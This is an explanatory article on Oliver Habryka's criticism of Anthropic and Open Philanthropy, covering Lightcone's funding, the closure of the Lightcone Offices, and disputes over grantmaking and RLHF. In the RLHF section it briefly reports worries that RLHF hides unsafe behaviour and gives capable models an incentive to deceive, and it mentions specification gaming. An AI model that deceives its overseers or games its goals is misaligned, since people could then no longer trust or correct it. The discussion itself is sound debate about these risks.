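# Oliver Habryka's criticism of Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, 2023–2025

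## Habryka, Lightcone and the people who paid for it

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that operates the discussion site LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in a former hotel. He has spent most of his working life building things for people who think advanced AI might kill everyone: a website, offices, events, and software for giving away money. Between 2023 and 2025 he also publicly criticized two institutions close to that work, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has been the largest funder of AI safety work and funded his own for years. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 with safety as their declared purpose.

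Funding ties are relevant to weighing Habryka's criticism of Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. The people involved are a small group, and several of those whose money kept Lightcone running also owned stakes in Anthropic.

### The communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Many of its members came to accept longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly. Extinction would eliminate that future, so longtermists consider preventing it a top priority, and many of them worry most about AI.

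The rationalist community grew out of essays about how to reason well, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, began posting around 2008. He soon moved them to a new site, LessWrong. Its readers wanted to think better, and many also came to share Yudkowsky's fear of AI. Effective altruists have their own site, the EA Forum, which has used LessWrong's code since 2019. Most of the dispute over Habryka's criticisms took place on these two sites.

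In Berkeley the groups are hard to separate. Someone might learn about AI risk from LessWrong, work at a nonprofit backed by an EA funder, and live in a group house with people from both groups. Habryka has attributed this concentration in one city largely to money. Most of these projects are charities that cannot support themselves, and people feared that funders would forget them if they were not nearby.

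### From a website to a hotel

Habryka's background is in EA as much as in LessWrong. He ran the first EA Global, which became the movement's main conference series, and as a student he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's coordinating body. He later said he left CEA with a low opinion of its honesty.

By then LessWrong was in decline. Yudkowsky had drifted away, and one aggrieved user was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked. The software was based on an old version of Reddit's code and gave moderators almost no way to stop him. Habryka, who was not much of a programmer at the time, got the caretaker's approval to write a new site and launched it in late 2017. He also promised the core contributors that he would keep it healthy for five years. He thought earlier revivals had failed because good writers would not put work into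 a site they expected to die, so a long commitment mattered about as much as better code. The plan seems to have worked, as activity was four to five times the 2017 level by the time of his fundraising post *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024).

The team soon did much more than run a website, and in October 2021 it took a new name, which Habryka explained in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021). It had just opened a shared workspace in Berkeley, the Lightcone Offices, which he closed in March 2023. For its next, much bigger project, Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel, for $16.5 million, spent at least $6 million more renovating it, and turned it into Lighthaven.

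Habryka also helped distribute other people's money. For about five years he spent 10–20% of his time as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to longtermist projects. He was also one of six "recommenders" in the grant round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The Fund (SFF) is a grant programme financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype.

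In rough outline, each recommender in the S-Process (short for "simulation process") estimates, for every applicant, how much good a further dollar would do as the grant gets larger. The funders state in the same form how much they want to delegate to each recommender. A spreadsheet then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and the funders can adjust the result. The process is designed to favour a project that one recommender is excited about over one that everybody finds acceptable. A recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but a funder could still make the grant.

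Habryka's team later turned the spreadsheet into software. It had helped distribute over $30 million by October 2021 and over $100 million by late 2024. His best guess was that it roughly doubled the good the money did, and he was more confident of a gain of 20–30%. He gave no calculation for these figures, so they are best read as his opinion of his own team's work. Lightcone then ran its own round, which Habryka (2023) announced in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. It offered $5 million in grants, with an answer within two weeks for applicants who chose the fast track.

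So he knew grantmaking as both a grantmaker and an applicant, which gives his later complaints about funders some authority. Holding both roles also cost Lightcone money. He never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for Lightcone, because his colleagues there would have had to judge him. At SFF, about half the recommenders have typically had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's application, many of them because they are his friends.

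### Where Lightcone's money came from

Three institutions paid for most of Lightcone's growth: Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In a rough calculation in 2024, Habryka put each one's share of the 2022 funding at about a third.

Open Philanthropy's share is the best documented, though the money belonged to Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's staff look for promising projects, investigate them and recommend grants. Good Ventures supplies most of the money they recommend spending, and it can refuse. Grantees have little reason to care about this second step while the foundation follows the advice, but it became important to Lightcone when Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to fund it.

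Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* records a grant of $300,000 in April 2020, and its *LessWrong — General Support (2021)* records another $460,000 in May 2021. In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $4.5 million over two years, this time for Lightcone as a whole. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* mentions the offices as well as the forum, and Good Ventures files the same money under "growing and empowering the EA community". The four grants total $5.26 million, most of it committed in the last few months before FTX fell.

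The amount FTX gave is less certain. After the exchange collapsed in November 2022, its bankruptcy estate tried to recover money that FTX had given away, and Lightcone settled for $1.7 million. Habryka described that as around half of what Lightcone had received, which would put the original grants at about $3.4 million. Legal fees took about another 15%. He says that FTX never paid for Lighthaven directly but encouraged him to expand aggressively, and that he had not planned for the campus to break even. Lightcone's yearly spending fell from $8 million to $3 million once the money was gone.

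Tallinn's role is larger than SFF's name suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" and organises applications and evaluations so that donors can decide where to give. Its first $2 million or so, in 2019, came from Tallinn through a Berkeley charity. He also lent Lightcone the full purchase price of the Rose Garden Inn and over $3 million more for building work. Lightcone signed the purchase agreement on 8 November 2022, the week FTX collapsed. Habryka once described the original debt as either the $16 million or a hotel. The loan stands at about $20 million, with interest of $1 million a year.

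When the FTX settlement came due, Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation also provided the $1.7 million for that. They treated it as an advance, so Tallinn would pay only half of whatever SFF's process recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million. By late 2024, Tallinn was Lightcone's mortgage lender and the main donor behind its one remaining large funder, and he had helped it settle a lawsuit. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* was partly an attempt to find other donors to rely on.

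### The same people and Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. FTX invested about $500 million in non-voting shares the following year. An Anthropic investor therefore backed each of Lightcone's three big funders.

Open Philanthropy also had a family tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

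The people best placed to fund criticism of Anthropic therefore had money in it or a spouse running it, though none of this shows that anyone altered a grant to suit a company. Readers who found Open Philanthropy too close to Anthropic could not simply point to SFF as an independent alternative, because Tallinn had invested in Anthropic earlier and more prominently than almost anyone.

Tallinn accepts that it is fair to ask why somebody who fears AI would invest in it. He argues that well-known AI founders raise money easily, so Anthropic would have found funding without him, very likely from ordinary venture capitalists. He also gives more when he is wealthier, and he thinks his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares would rise in value. The weakness in this argument is that early investment from someone known for worrying about extinction is also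 a kind of endorsement. Tallinn grants that this may have helped Anthropic recruit, though he is unsure. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong writer, turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or bias his own judgement in its favour.

After 2022, Habryka had a financial reason not to attack Anthropic, since his largest creditor held shares in it. Financial self-interest therefore doesn't explain his criticism, though that doesn't make his arguments right. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's funding has since become more closely connected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 names them as joint sources of many grants, including Lightcone's, and $3,011,000 of that money appears to be Moskovitz's.

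### What he had said before 2023

His remarks dated to this period relate only indirectly to Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. The warmest comes from the October 2021 announcement, about half a year after Anthropic's launch: "This community of rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists has achieved an enormous amount". He was describing the community as a whole in a job advertisement, where a positive tone is expected.

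The same month, Habryka was less cheerful in a comment thread about Leverage Research, a secretive group with many ties to EA. He wrote that other organisations, CEA among them, had "engaged in PR control in various harmful but less legible ways", though he thought Leverage much worse because it had lied outright and threatened people. So he was already worried in 2021 that respectable EA institutions manage their image at the expense of the truth, a year before the collapse of FTX gave others reason to worry about the same thing.

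On Anthropic, the closest thing is a comment Habryka wrote between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and mid-March 2023. It was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Many safety researchers regarded RLHF as alignment work. Habryka thought it had removed an obstacle to selling the models, and he guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as something like $10 billion of investment. When he considered whether other labs would have got there anyway, he did not use Anthropic as a test case, because it was "in substantial parts the same employees" as OpenAI.

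The remark is an aside about staffing more than a judgment of the company. He added that he had been having this argument for two years, which dates it to about the time of Anthropic's founding. If he remembered correctly, he already believed in 2021 that people who meant to make AI safe were helping to make it profitable. That belief could easily lead to doubts about a company that set out to do both, though he does not express such doubts in the comment.

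Habryka's public silence about a funder doesn't show that he approved of it. A man who depends on a funder has obvious reasons not to criticise it in public, and Habryka has admitted to keeping quiet in this way. In the 2021 thread he mentioned many bad experiences with Leverage from 2015 to 2017 that he had never written up, partly because of legal threats that Leverage and CEA had made against people around him. He also had doubts about FTX while its money was paying for his projects, and did not share them widely. In 2023 he called that "one of the worst mistakes of my career".

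## Why he closed the Lightcone Offices in 2023

Lightcone ran its rented offices in Berkeley from August 2021 until 24 March 2023. About 500 to 600 people used them, including guests, and three small research organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main offices there. Rent was $70,000 a month, doubling for five or six months when Lightcone also had a second floor, and food and drink cost about $35,000 a month. Lightcone put the total cost at close to $3 million. Money doesn't seem to have been the reason for the closure, since Habryka's colleague Ben Pace expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

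*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) collects reasons written at different times. The oldest text is a list of worries that Habryka dated to October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed. The post also includes messages that he and Pace posted on the office's Slack on 26 January 2023. They published these texts in March with a short introduction, because that was easier than writing a proper retrospective.

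In the October list, Habryka already feared that much of his recent work had been bad for the world. The list doesn't mention FTX, which suggests that FTX wasn't what changed his mind. The date relies on his own account, since he hadn't published the list at the time.

### The argument

Lightcone's work did good only indirectly, by giving desks and lunches to people who were supposed to solve the important problems. So Habryka thought the offices were worth running only if the community around them was roughly on track. He had believed it was, and had seen his job as supporting something that already worked, but by January 2023 he had largely stopped believing this. Lightcone was also growing the community "pretty indiscriminately", so it could not count on its help reaching the good parts. If the community as a whole did harm, the offices might be adding to it.

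Habryka thought the offices were likely enough to be causing harm that he could no longer justify the effort and money. He said he was not confident about the details, respected many of the people involved, and would probably come back to building the community with new conviction. He has not done so with EA, at least. In his later EA Forum profile, he wrote that he no longer posts there and that EA is probably causing large harm.

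One commenter asked why Lightcone had not admitted only the people it trusted. Pace answered that Lightcone had set out to serve the EA community and couldn't decide alone who belonged to it. In the final year he had mostly judged this by whether someone was in good standing, which could mean having widely read research or a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. He compared Lightcone to a marketing department that may do its job well and still help a chief executive who is stealing. Habryka added that a large part of what the offices did was lead people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't say how many, but if he was right, the offices contributed fairly directly to the harm he feared.

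This explains what was wrong with the offices better than it explains why Lightcone had to close them, since a stricter guest list might have been enough. Pace also had more ordinary reasons: running two sites was a distraction, and he found it hard to experiment with an office once people had settled in. For most of the final six months he still thought the offices were worth running, but he believed the team could do something better. It was mainly Habryka who feared they were doing active harm.

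### Was FTX typical?

In January Habryka wrote that FTX was unusual in scale, but that its causes were not especially unusual. He thought the wider community treated honesty in a similar way and was similarly willing to pursue aggressive plans because a crude calculation favoured them.

Much of his evidence came from CEA. In a podcast interview within about ten days of the Slack messages, he said some people there had secretly answered to managers at Leverage Research, and that insiders called them "spies". He also said the chief operating officer had done most of the chief executive's job for over a year and deliberately kept this from the staff, who might have interfered. He was struck by how little anyone minded.

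These are one former employee's memories of one organisation. He has also corrected some of what he wrote about William MacAskill, the philosopher who was nominally chief executive for part of that time. The two later compared notes and concluded that people working under MacAskill had probably lied to them both, which still reflects badly on CEA.

Yudkowsky thought EAs were exaggerating their own importance. In *Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing* (2022), he blamed FTX itself. He pointed out that the company had paid $210 million to put its name on an e-sports team, more than the roughly $140 million he believed it had given to EA causes. The best account he had read of the collapse attributed it to failed trading strategies, terrible accounting and stimulants, and did not mention EA as a cause.

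FTX's donations to EA are a poor measure here, because Habryka was concerned with what EA had given to FTX. He made that case in a thread under posts by Quadratic Reciprocity, a pseudonymous EA Forum user. Almost all the early staff of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, were heavily involved in EA, and some of its early money came from EA funders. Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, had said before the collapse that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA". Habryka also argued that if EA takes some credit for Moskovitz's giving, it must take some blame for Bankman-Fried's fraud.

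Habryka's opponent in the thread thought that Bankman-Fried wanted status and would probably have committed some fraud even without EA. After Habryka described the early staff, the opponent conceded that EA was at least "highly complicit", but still thought it mattered whether the crime would have happened anyway.

Habryka made the stronger argument in that exchange, but it was about whether EA helped to create FTX. That could be true even if most EA organisations didn't resemble FTX, and his evidence of a resemblance outside CEA was weak. Pace gave a reason to worry even if FTX was a rare exception. He expected that Lightcone would have let Bankman-Fried work in the offices if they had existed when he was starting Alameda, because Bankman-Fried had the right friends and ethical views, and respected EAs were already willing to work for him.

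### RLHF and the money that followed

Habryka had three objections to RLHF in October. He thought that it makes unsafe models look well behaved, so people worry less, that it leads to new products, which bring more money into AI research, and that it would give more capable models a strong incentive to deceive. The dispute that followed was mostly about RLHF's effect on funding.

Habryka made his guess that ChatGPT was worth $10 billion of extra investment in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in the post and guessed that it had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He argued in the comments that OpenAI could have had much the same success by training a model to imitate good sample dialogues. Another commenter attributed the excitement about ChatGPT to its free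 and convenient chat window.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed about how much $10 billion would speed up AI. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano accepted that and estimated that it would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka replied that this money was aimed more directly at human-level AI than most AI investment, and should count for perhaps three to five times as much. Multiplying the two estimates gives three to ten weeks.

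Everything in this calculation is a guess, but even ten weeks is a modest effect for something so prominent in his argument. He also worried about a less likely but much worse possibility, that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when analysts reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot called Sydney to its Bing search engine, and it soon became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, Habryka called it "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. If the guess was correct, Sydney is evidence against the idea that Christiano's alternative, imitation, would have worked nearly as well. But Sydney was only one product, and its launch could have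 gone badly for other reasons.

### Did worrying about AI speed it up?

Habryka's concern about RLHF was part of a broader fear that people who worried about AI had helped to build it. In January he wrote that the EA, rationalist and alignment communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He particularly distrusted Anthropic's plan. He would have felt better about a world without any of the three companies, though he was "quite uncertain". He also thought talk of AI risk had made more people eager to race towards powerful AI than cautious about it.

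One reader remembered Habryka suggesting in conversation that the communities had brought powerful AI forward by more than a decade. Habryka called that very unlikely and put the probability at about 3%. He argued that computing gets cheaper, so somebody would have tried today's methods within ten years anyway. Another commenter estimated around five years. Habryka's 3% applies only to a speedup of more than a decade, so it is consistent with anything from a few months to most of a decade.

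In October he had gone further, crediting people concerned about AI risk with "a very substantial fraction" of all progress towards human-level AI. A reply under Christiano's post gives some reason to doubt this. Ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it with large amounts of text was unrelated to alignment. This does less to undermine the claim about founding companies, because OpenAI was one of those companies.

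Pace had named rationalist institutions, such as Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as examples of the values he wanted to support, and had put CEA on the other side with FTX and OpenAI. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that if spreading the idea of dangerous AI made AI arrive sooner, the rationalists are more to blame than the people buying malaria nets. This seems to me a sound objection to Pace's contrast. It applies less to Habryka, who counted his own work on LessWrong among the things that might have done harm.

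How bad any of this is depends on how dangerous AI is. One reader, who had cut his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 80% to between 1% and 10%, thought Lightcone's influence had been large and good.

### Making alignment "seem legit"

Habryka also criticized alignment research itself. In October he wrote that a "really substantial fraction" of the people doing it mainly wanted to "make AI Alignment seem legit". He thought they chose projects for their effect on the field's standing, when they should have been asking what would help align an AI. In the podcast interview he traced the habit to around 2015, when people settled on the terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment" partly because they sounded normal.

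One commenter estimated the share at 10–20% of the field, and added that most people who weren't trying to solve alignment were open about it. Habryka replied that he would put all of DeepMind's safety work in the category. He gave the example of DeepMind's list of "specification gaming" cases, in which an AI system meets its goal as literally stated but not as intended. He liked the list's effects, so he evidently did not think everything in the category was bad.

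Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that a fair amount of the safety work there, especially his own, was meant to make the problem look legitimate, and he defended doing this. But he called it "pretty wild" to say that all of the work had that purpose, and listed projects on supervising advanced models, understanding their inner workings and studying deception. Habryka said he had got the idea from Shah, whom he remembered saying that basically all of this work was about convincing colleagues that the problem was real. He explained that he was classifying the work by motive, and that people with that motive would also do some alignment research. Shah was surprised, and suggested things he might have said that Habryka had misunderstood.

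Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Another commenter noted that showing sceptical colleagues a real danger is different from making weak research look respectable. The percentage also depends on whether "the field" includes everyone who ever received an AI safety grant. Even so, this is one of Habryka's weaker claims, because it requires him to know what other people want, and the person he was relying on did not recognise the description.

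He had better evidence that concern for reputation was affecting the community. Several influential people had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts and comments or to threaten their authors with moderation. The subjects included OpenAI's attitude to alignment and the use of gene drives against malaria. He wrote that none of these people had first posted a counterargument.

### His doubts about himself

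Habryka suspected that some of this was rationalisation. His surroundings had become more professional and had lost things he liked, and he thought people in that position "often come up with fancy rationalizations" for preferring the past. He felt threatened by the growing prestige of machine-learning skills and worried about being left out of inner circles. He also called it "probably a terrible mistake" to have given in to pressure to keep interesting but awkward people out of the offices.

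Habryka's alienation is a good reason to discount some of his claims more than others. For instance, he wrote that people thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley, but admitted he didn't know whether the evidence supported this. Someone who felt alienated there would be quick to believe it. His mood has less bearing on his estimate of how much money followed ChatGPT.

### The reception, and the question of Lighthaven

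Many readers thanked Lightcone. One who had spent a summer there during an alignment research training programme said that having others around had more than tripled how fast they learned. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, and came away more hopeful about this sort of work. This does not answer Habryka's criticism, which was about the offices' effect on the world rather than their usefulness to the people inside.

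The post raised the possibility that the EA and rationality communities were "incredibly net negative", which another reader complained was "a hell of a take to be buried in a post about closing offices". A member of the team replied that they were still working through their thoughts and wanted to share their reasoning without agonising over an official position. A different reader asked what the communities were doing wrong now, as opposed to years ago. Habryka, blunter than he had been in January, pointed to FTX, and to OpenAI and Anthropic as central players in "an extremely bad AI arms race".

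By early 2025 Lighthaven was a priority for Lightcone, and a reader asked whether it was just a more lavish version of the offices. Pace answered that the team had come to regret investing in that particular community, but had never decided that physical spaces were unimportant. In January 2023 he had already said he would prefer something like "an ongoing festival", with events for different audiences, to an office that supported a fixed group of people. This reasonably answers the worry about indiscriminate help, because the team can choose a venue's events one at a time.

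The hotel, where Lightcone had originally planned to move the offices, was also much harder to give up. In the podcast interview, Habryka estimated that getting rid of it would cost around $2 million in fees and losses, whereas he could set up new rented offices in about three months if he changed his mind. Interest on the hotel loan was lower than the rent on comparable office space. At the hotel, he wanted to host many different groups, see which had a culture worth building on, and then add perhaps one regular a month, rather than invite 200 people in the first week as he had at the offices.

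## The case against Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and by default to enter no new ones. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, announced this on the EA Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) and apologised to the grantees who would lose money. The only topic he named was research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which his staff had hoped to start funding. Readers worked out that the list also included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and much of the rationalist community, including Lightcone.

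By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy had already told him in 2023, after six months of delays, that it would fund LessWrong but none of his other projects. Now it could not recommend a grant to Lightcone for anything. Habryka was therefore criticizing decisions that had cost his organisation one of its main sources of income, which is a reason to be careful with his claims about other people's motives. The lost funding can't fully explain his criticism, because he had lost trust in the wider community before either cut.

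Habryka and Moskovitz argued about the decision at length in the comments. Moskovitz has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, though it is clear from the replies that they are his. One commenter said they had never seen anyone but Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz, and thought Habryka was frustrated with nearly everyone outside Lightcone's circle. Habryka replied with a long list of outsiders whose work he was grateful for, including DeepMind's safety team and almost everything Karnofsky had written. Another commenter said they had heard grantees complain about Open Philanthropy for years, but had also heard a lot of praise.

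### Other funders

Habryka said he had spent years on projects meant to bring in more donors (SFF and Lightspeed Grants), and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. He held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for the field's dependence on a single donor.

A commenter under *An update from Good Ventures* found this odd, since Tallinn already wanted to give money away through these projects. The commenter argued that the field gained an independent donor if Tallinn paid for them, whereas Open Philanthropy would only be handing its own money to another set of grantmakers, and could take it back later. Habryka replied that he had asked for development and running costs, not money to give away, and that Lightspeed was meant to attract donors besides Tallinn. He agreed that leaving Tallinn to pay was "not a crazy decision", but thought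 the discouragement had done more damage. He said he had picked it up mostly from chance conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them, and that his grantmakers had turned Lightspeed down without asking what it would cost.

Outsiders can't check what was said in those conversations, but Moskovitz did not dispute the account. He was sorry that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. When FTX arrived, he had felt that the field was finally getting several large donors, and once FTX was gone he worried again about having too few. Another commenter said that many senior EAs had bet everything on two funders and had discouraged people from earning money to donate. This supports Habryka's description of the climate but spreads the blame well beyond Open Philanthropy. The weakest step in Habryka's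 argument is the assumption that more support for Lightspeed would have produced another large donor.

Habryka had also urged Open Philanthropy many times to set up an endowment, a lump sum that an independent organisation could give away as it liked. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him it was naive to expect critics to excuse him because someone else had picked the grants, and he came to agree. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019 Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin, and people in the city still blamed Moskovitz, who had not voted for Boudin.

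Habryka accepted that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but he wanted one anyway because it would have made the funding more independent. Moskovitz wanted other donors to share the burden of defending grants, and an endowment would have left that burden with him.

### From fewer areas to a blacklist

Habryka argued that if a funder leaves one area, a group that works in several should still be able to get money for the others. Lightcone could not get a grant, even though it worked on AI safety, which was still a priority for Good Ventures. From an email he had received and what he heard privately, he concluded that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions". On LessWrong, he later named other groups he believed were in the same position: SPARC and ESPR, which run summer programmes for talented teenagers, and a cluster of rationality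 and AI safety projects in the Czech Republic. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that groups doing excluded work could not get funding for their other work, with occasional exceptions for groups that did only a little of the excluded work.

Moskovitz largely agreed. He had first tried to deal with individual grants, but couldn't tell from his impressions at the time which would cause trouble later. He could not get to know every grantee, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the decisions to them. So he had used "broad strokes", knowing that some good projects would lose out. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote in the thread under *An update from Good Ventures*, even if funding it seemed good in expectation. So Habryka was right that the decision excluded a community as well as a set of topics. Habryka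 thanked Moskovitz for saying so and thought Berger's announcement should have been clearer, though he would not have called it lying.

The two men disagreed more about the motive. Good Ventures had attributed the cuts to its limited capacity, which Habryka suspected was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value the work and were avoiding things that would hurt their public reputation or were "weird" enough to harm them in other ways. Moskovitz said he thought all the areas were valuable in expectation. He first called Habryka's remark about reputation and weirdness basically right, then took that back when readers remembered only the part about reputation.

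He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". Energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all scarcer for him than money. He was anxious, for instance, about retribution for his spending on national politics that year, but he was willing to bear that because he believed in the work. He felt differently about insect welfare. It cost little, but after thinking about it for a long time he was still not convinced that it was a better use of his effort than chickens, cows or pigs. Open Philanthropy kept adding small areas like this as it expanded, and he deferred to its staff for years until this became too much.

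Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money paid for. He did not want to read that someone he loathed had been given a platform and then discover that he had financed it. He thought rationalists welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both unpopular and true, and that this had become a kind of purity test. One commenter guessed that he was thinking of Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lighthaven, and objected that it was as much an EA event as a rationalist one. Moskovitz answered that rationalists were the ones who made room for such people, even in spaces where they were guests.

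A donor who feels this way would object even if nobody found out about the grant, so "reputation" is a poor word for the concern. Habryka also disagreed with the principle. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable, but he believed that someone who runs a forum should let its users form their own opinions of each other. He argued that platforms that work properly almost always host people their creators can't stand.

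His simpler answer to the complaint about limited energy was that the public lets billionaires buy yachts without demanding an explanation, so Moskovitz could fund good projects without defending each one. The Boudin affair suggests that this is too optimistic, at least for grants that involve politics.

Habryka also expected the cuts to backfire. He believed strange and neglected research had attracted some of the field's other big donors, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz doubted that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's earlier grants, and he thought a different approach might have attracted a much larger coalition. Neither offered evidence beyond his own sense of what donors like. A commenter noted that nearly all of the past year's bad press had been about AI risk and FTX, and that Good Ventures was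 still funding AI risk. Moskovitz replied that he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

### Grantees and criticism of Anthropic

Moskovitz accepted, on Habryka's word, that his decisions were having a chilling effect on people who depended on his money. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

Habryka described the effect in more detail on LessWrong, in reply to Michael Dickens, who had argued that Open Philanthropy could not be trusted on AI safety, partly because its staff had connections with people at Anthropic. Habryka thought the problem was broader. He warned that he was speculating about behaviour that people had reasons to disguise, and that he was more likely than usual to be wrong. To get a longtermist grant, he wrote, a person had to seem unlikely to say anything controversial or to become a political opponent of Open Philanthropy. He wrote that nobody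 would state these conditions, because doing so could cause a scandal, and that people who failed to infer them would get less and less money.

Habryka was quite restrained about Anthropic. He thought it had become safe for grantees to criticize OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy's relations with the company had collapsed after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Criticizing Anthropic, he said, was still "slightly risky". A grantee could safely mix complaints with praise, but calling the company harmful or saying that it should stop was riskier. He thought Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable about this, and that its concern for reputation did more damage elsewhere. He gave no example of a grantee who had lost funding for criticizing Anthropic.

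Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, tried in late 2024 to correct what he considered misconceptions about its funding. A colleague collected examples of staff and grantees publicly criticizing leading AI companies. The list had a few mistakes, such as including two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The list is decent evidence that grantees could criticize AI companies and keep their grants. But it would not include people who stayed silent, and Habryka was talking about one company and mainly about one kind of criticism.

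Another commenter on LessWrong, who was more comfortable than Habryka with political caution, described similar pressure. The commenter said that people close to Open Philanthropy were expected to check with others before speaking out, and that it had tried to stop several efforts to explain AI risk bluntly to policymakers. The commenter also thought that the pressure had eased over time and that some of the interventions might have prevented harm. Together with Moskovitz's admission, this account makes some chilling effect likely, though how much of it had to do with Anthropic is unclear.

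Muehlhauser also corrected Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Habryka had attributed this to Moskovitz's support for the Democrats, and feared that so much one-sided money would turn AI policy into a partisan issue. Muehlhauser replied that his team had been looking for right-of-centre projects for years and regularly recommended them to other donors, but that they were short of good projects rather than money. After a reader asked about Good Ventures, he confirmed that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy, which was a real but much narrower restriction than Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures also funded work with both parties, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place people in Democratic and Republican congressional offices.

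Whether other donors could fill such gaps depends on how much they give. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka replied that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, while the largest outside project under discussion brought in about $20 million a year from other donors. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, so it would take three such projects to reach 5%. Muehlhauser did not want to spend more time on the argument. Habryka's figure seems reasonable for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but he conceded that the share might be much lower in AI policy, the area where he had complained about politics.

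### "Quite bad for the world"

Late in the exchange, Habryka told Moskovitz that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", and added that most readers would disagree. One reader asked him to explain, saying he had given reasons to think the portfolio was worse than it could have been, but none to think it did harm. Another linked to Habryka's reply to Dickens.

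He argued there mostly that the money rewarded caution, left everyone in the field guessing at unwritten rules, and pushed out the people who had created it. He doubted that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or the economist Robin Hanson could still get a grant for the work they considered most important. In the exchange with Moskovitz, he had compared Open Philanthropy to a manager who hires too fast and neglects the company's culture. He said it had spent millions on growing EA and AI safety without supporting the institutions that would let all these people think and argue well. Without that support, getting a few things wrong could "flip the sign" of everything else.

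The list of excluded people was not entirely accurate. Habryka admitted that Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, another early thinker about AI risk, could probably get grants. One researcher replied that many of the field's early members no longer needed grants because they worked at AI companies or for governments. Habryka thought the companies' incentives were even worse. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka said he was talking about Open Philanthropy as it had become since 2023.

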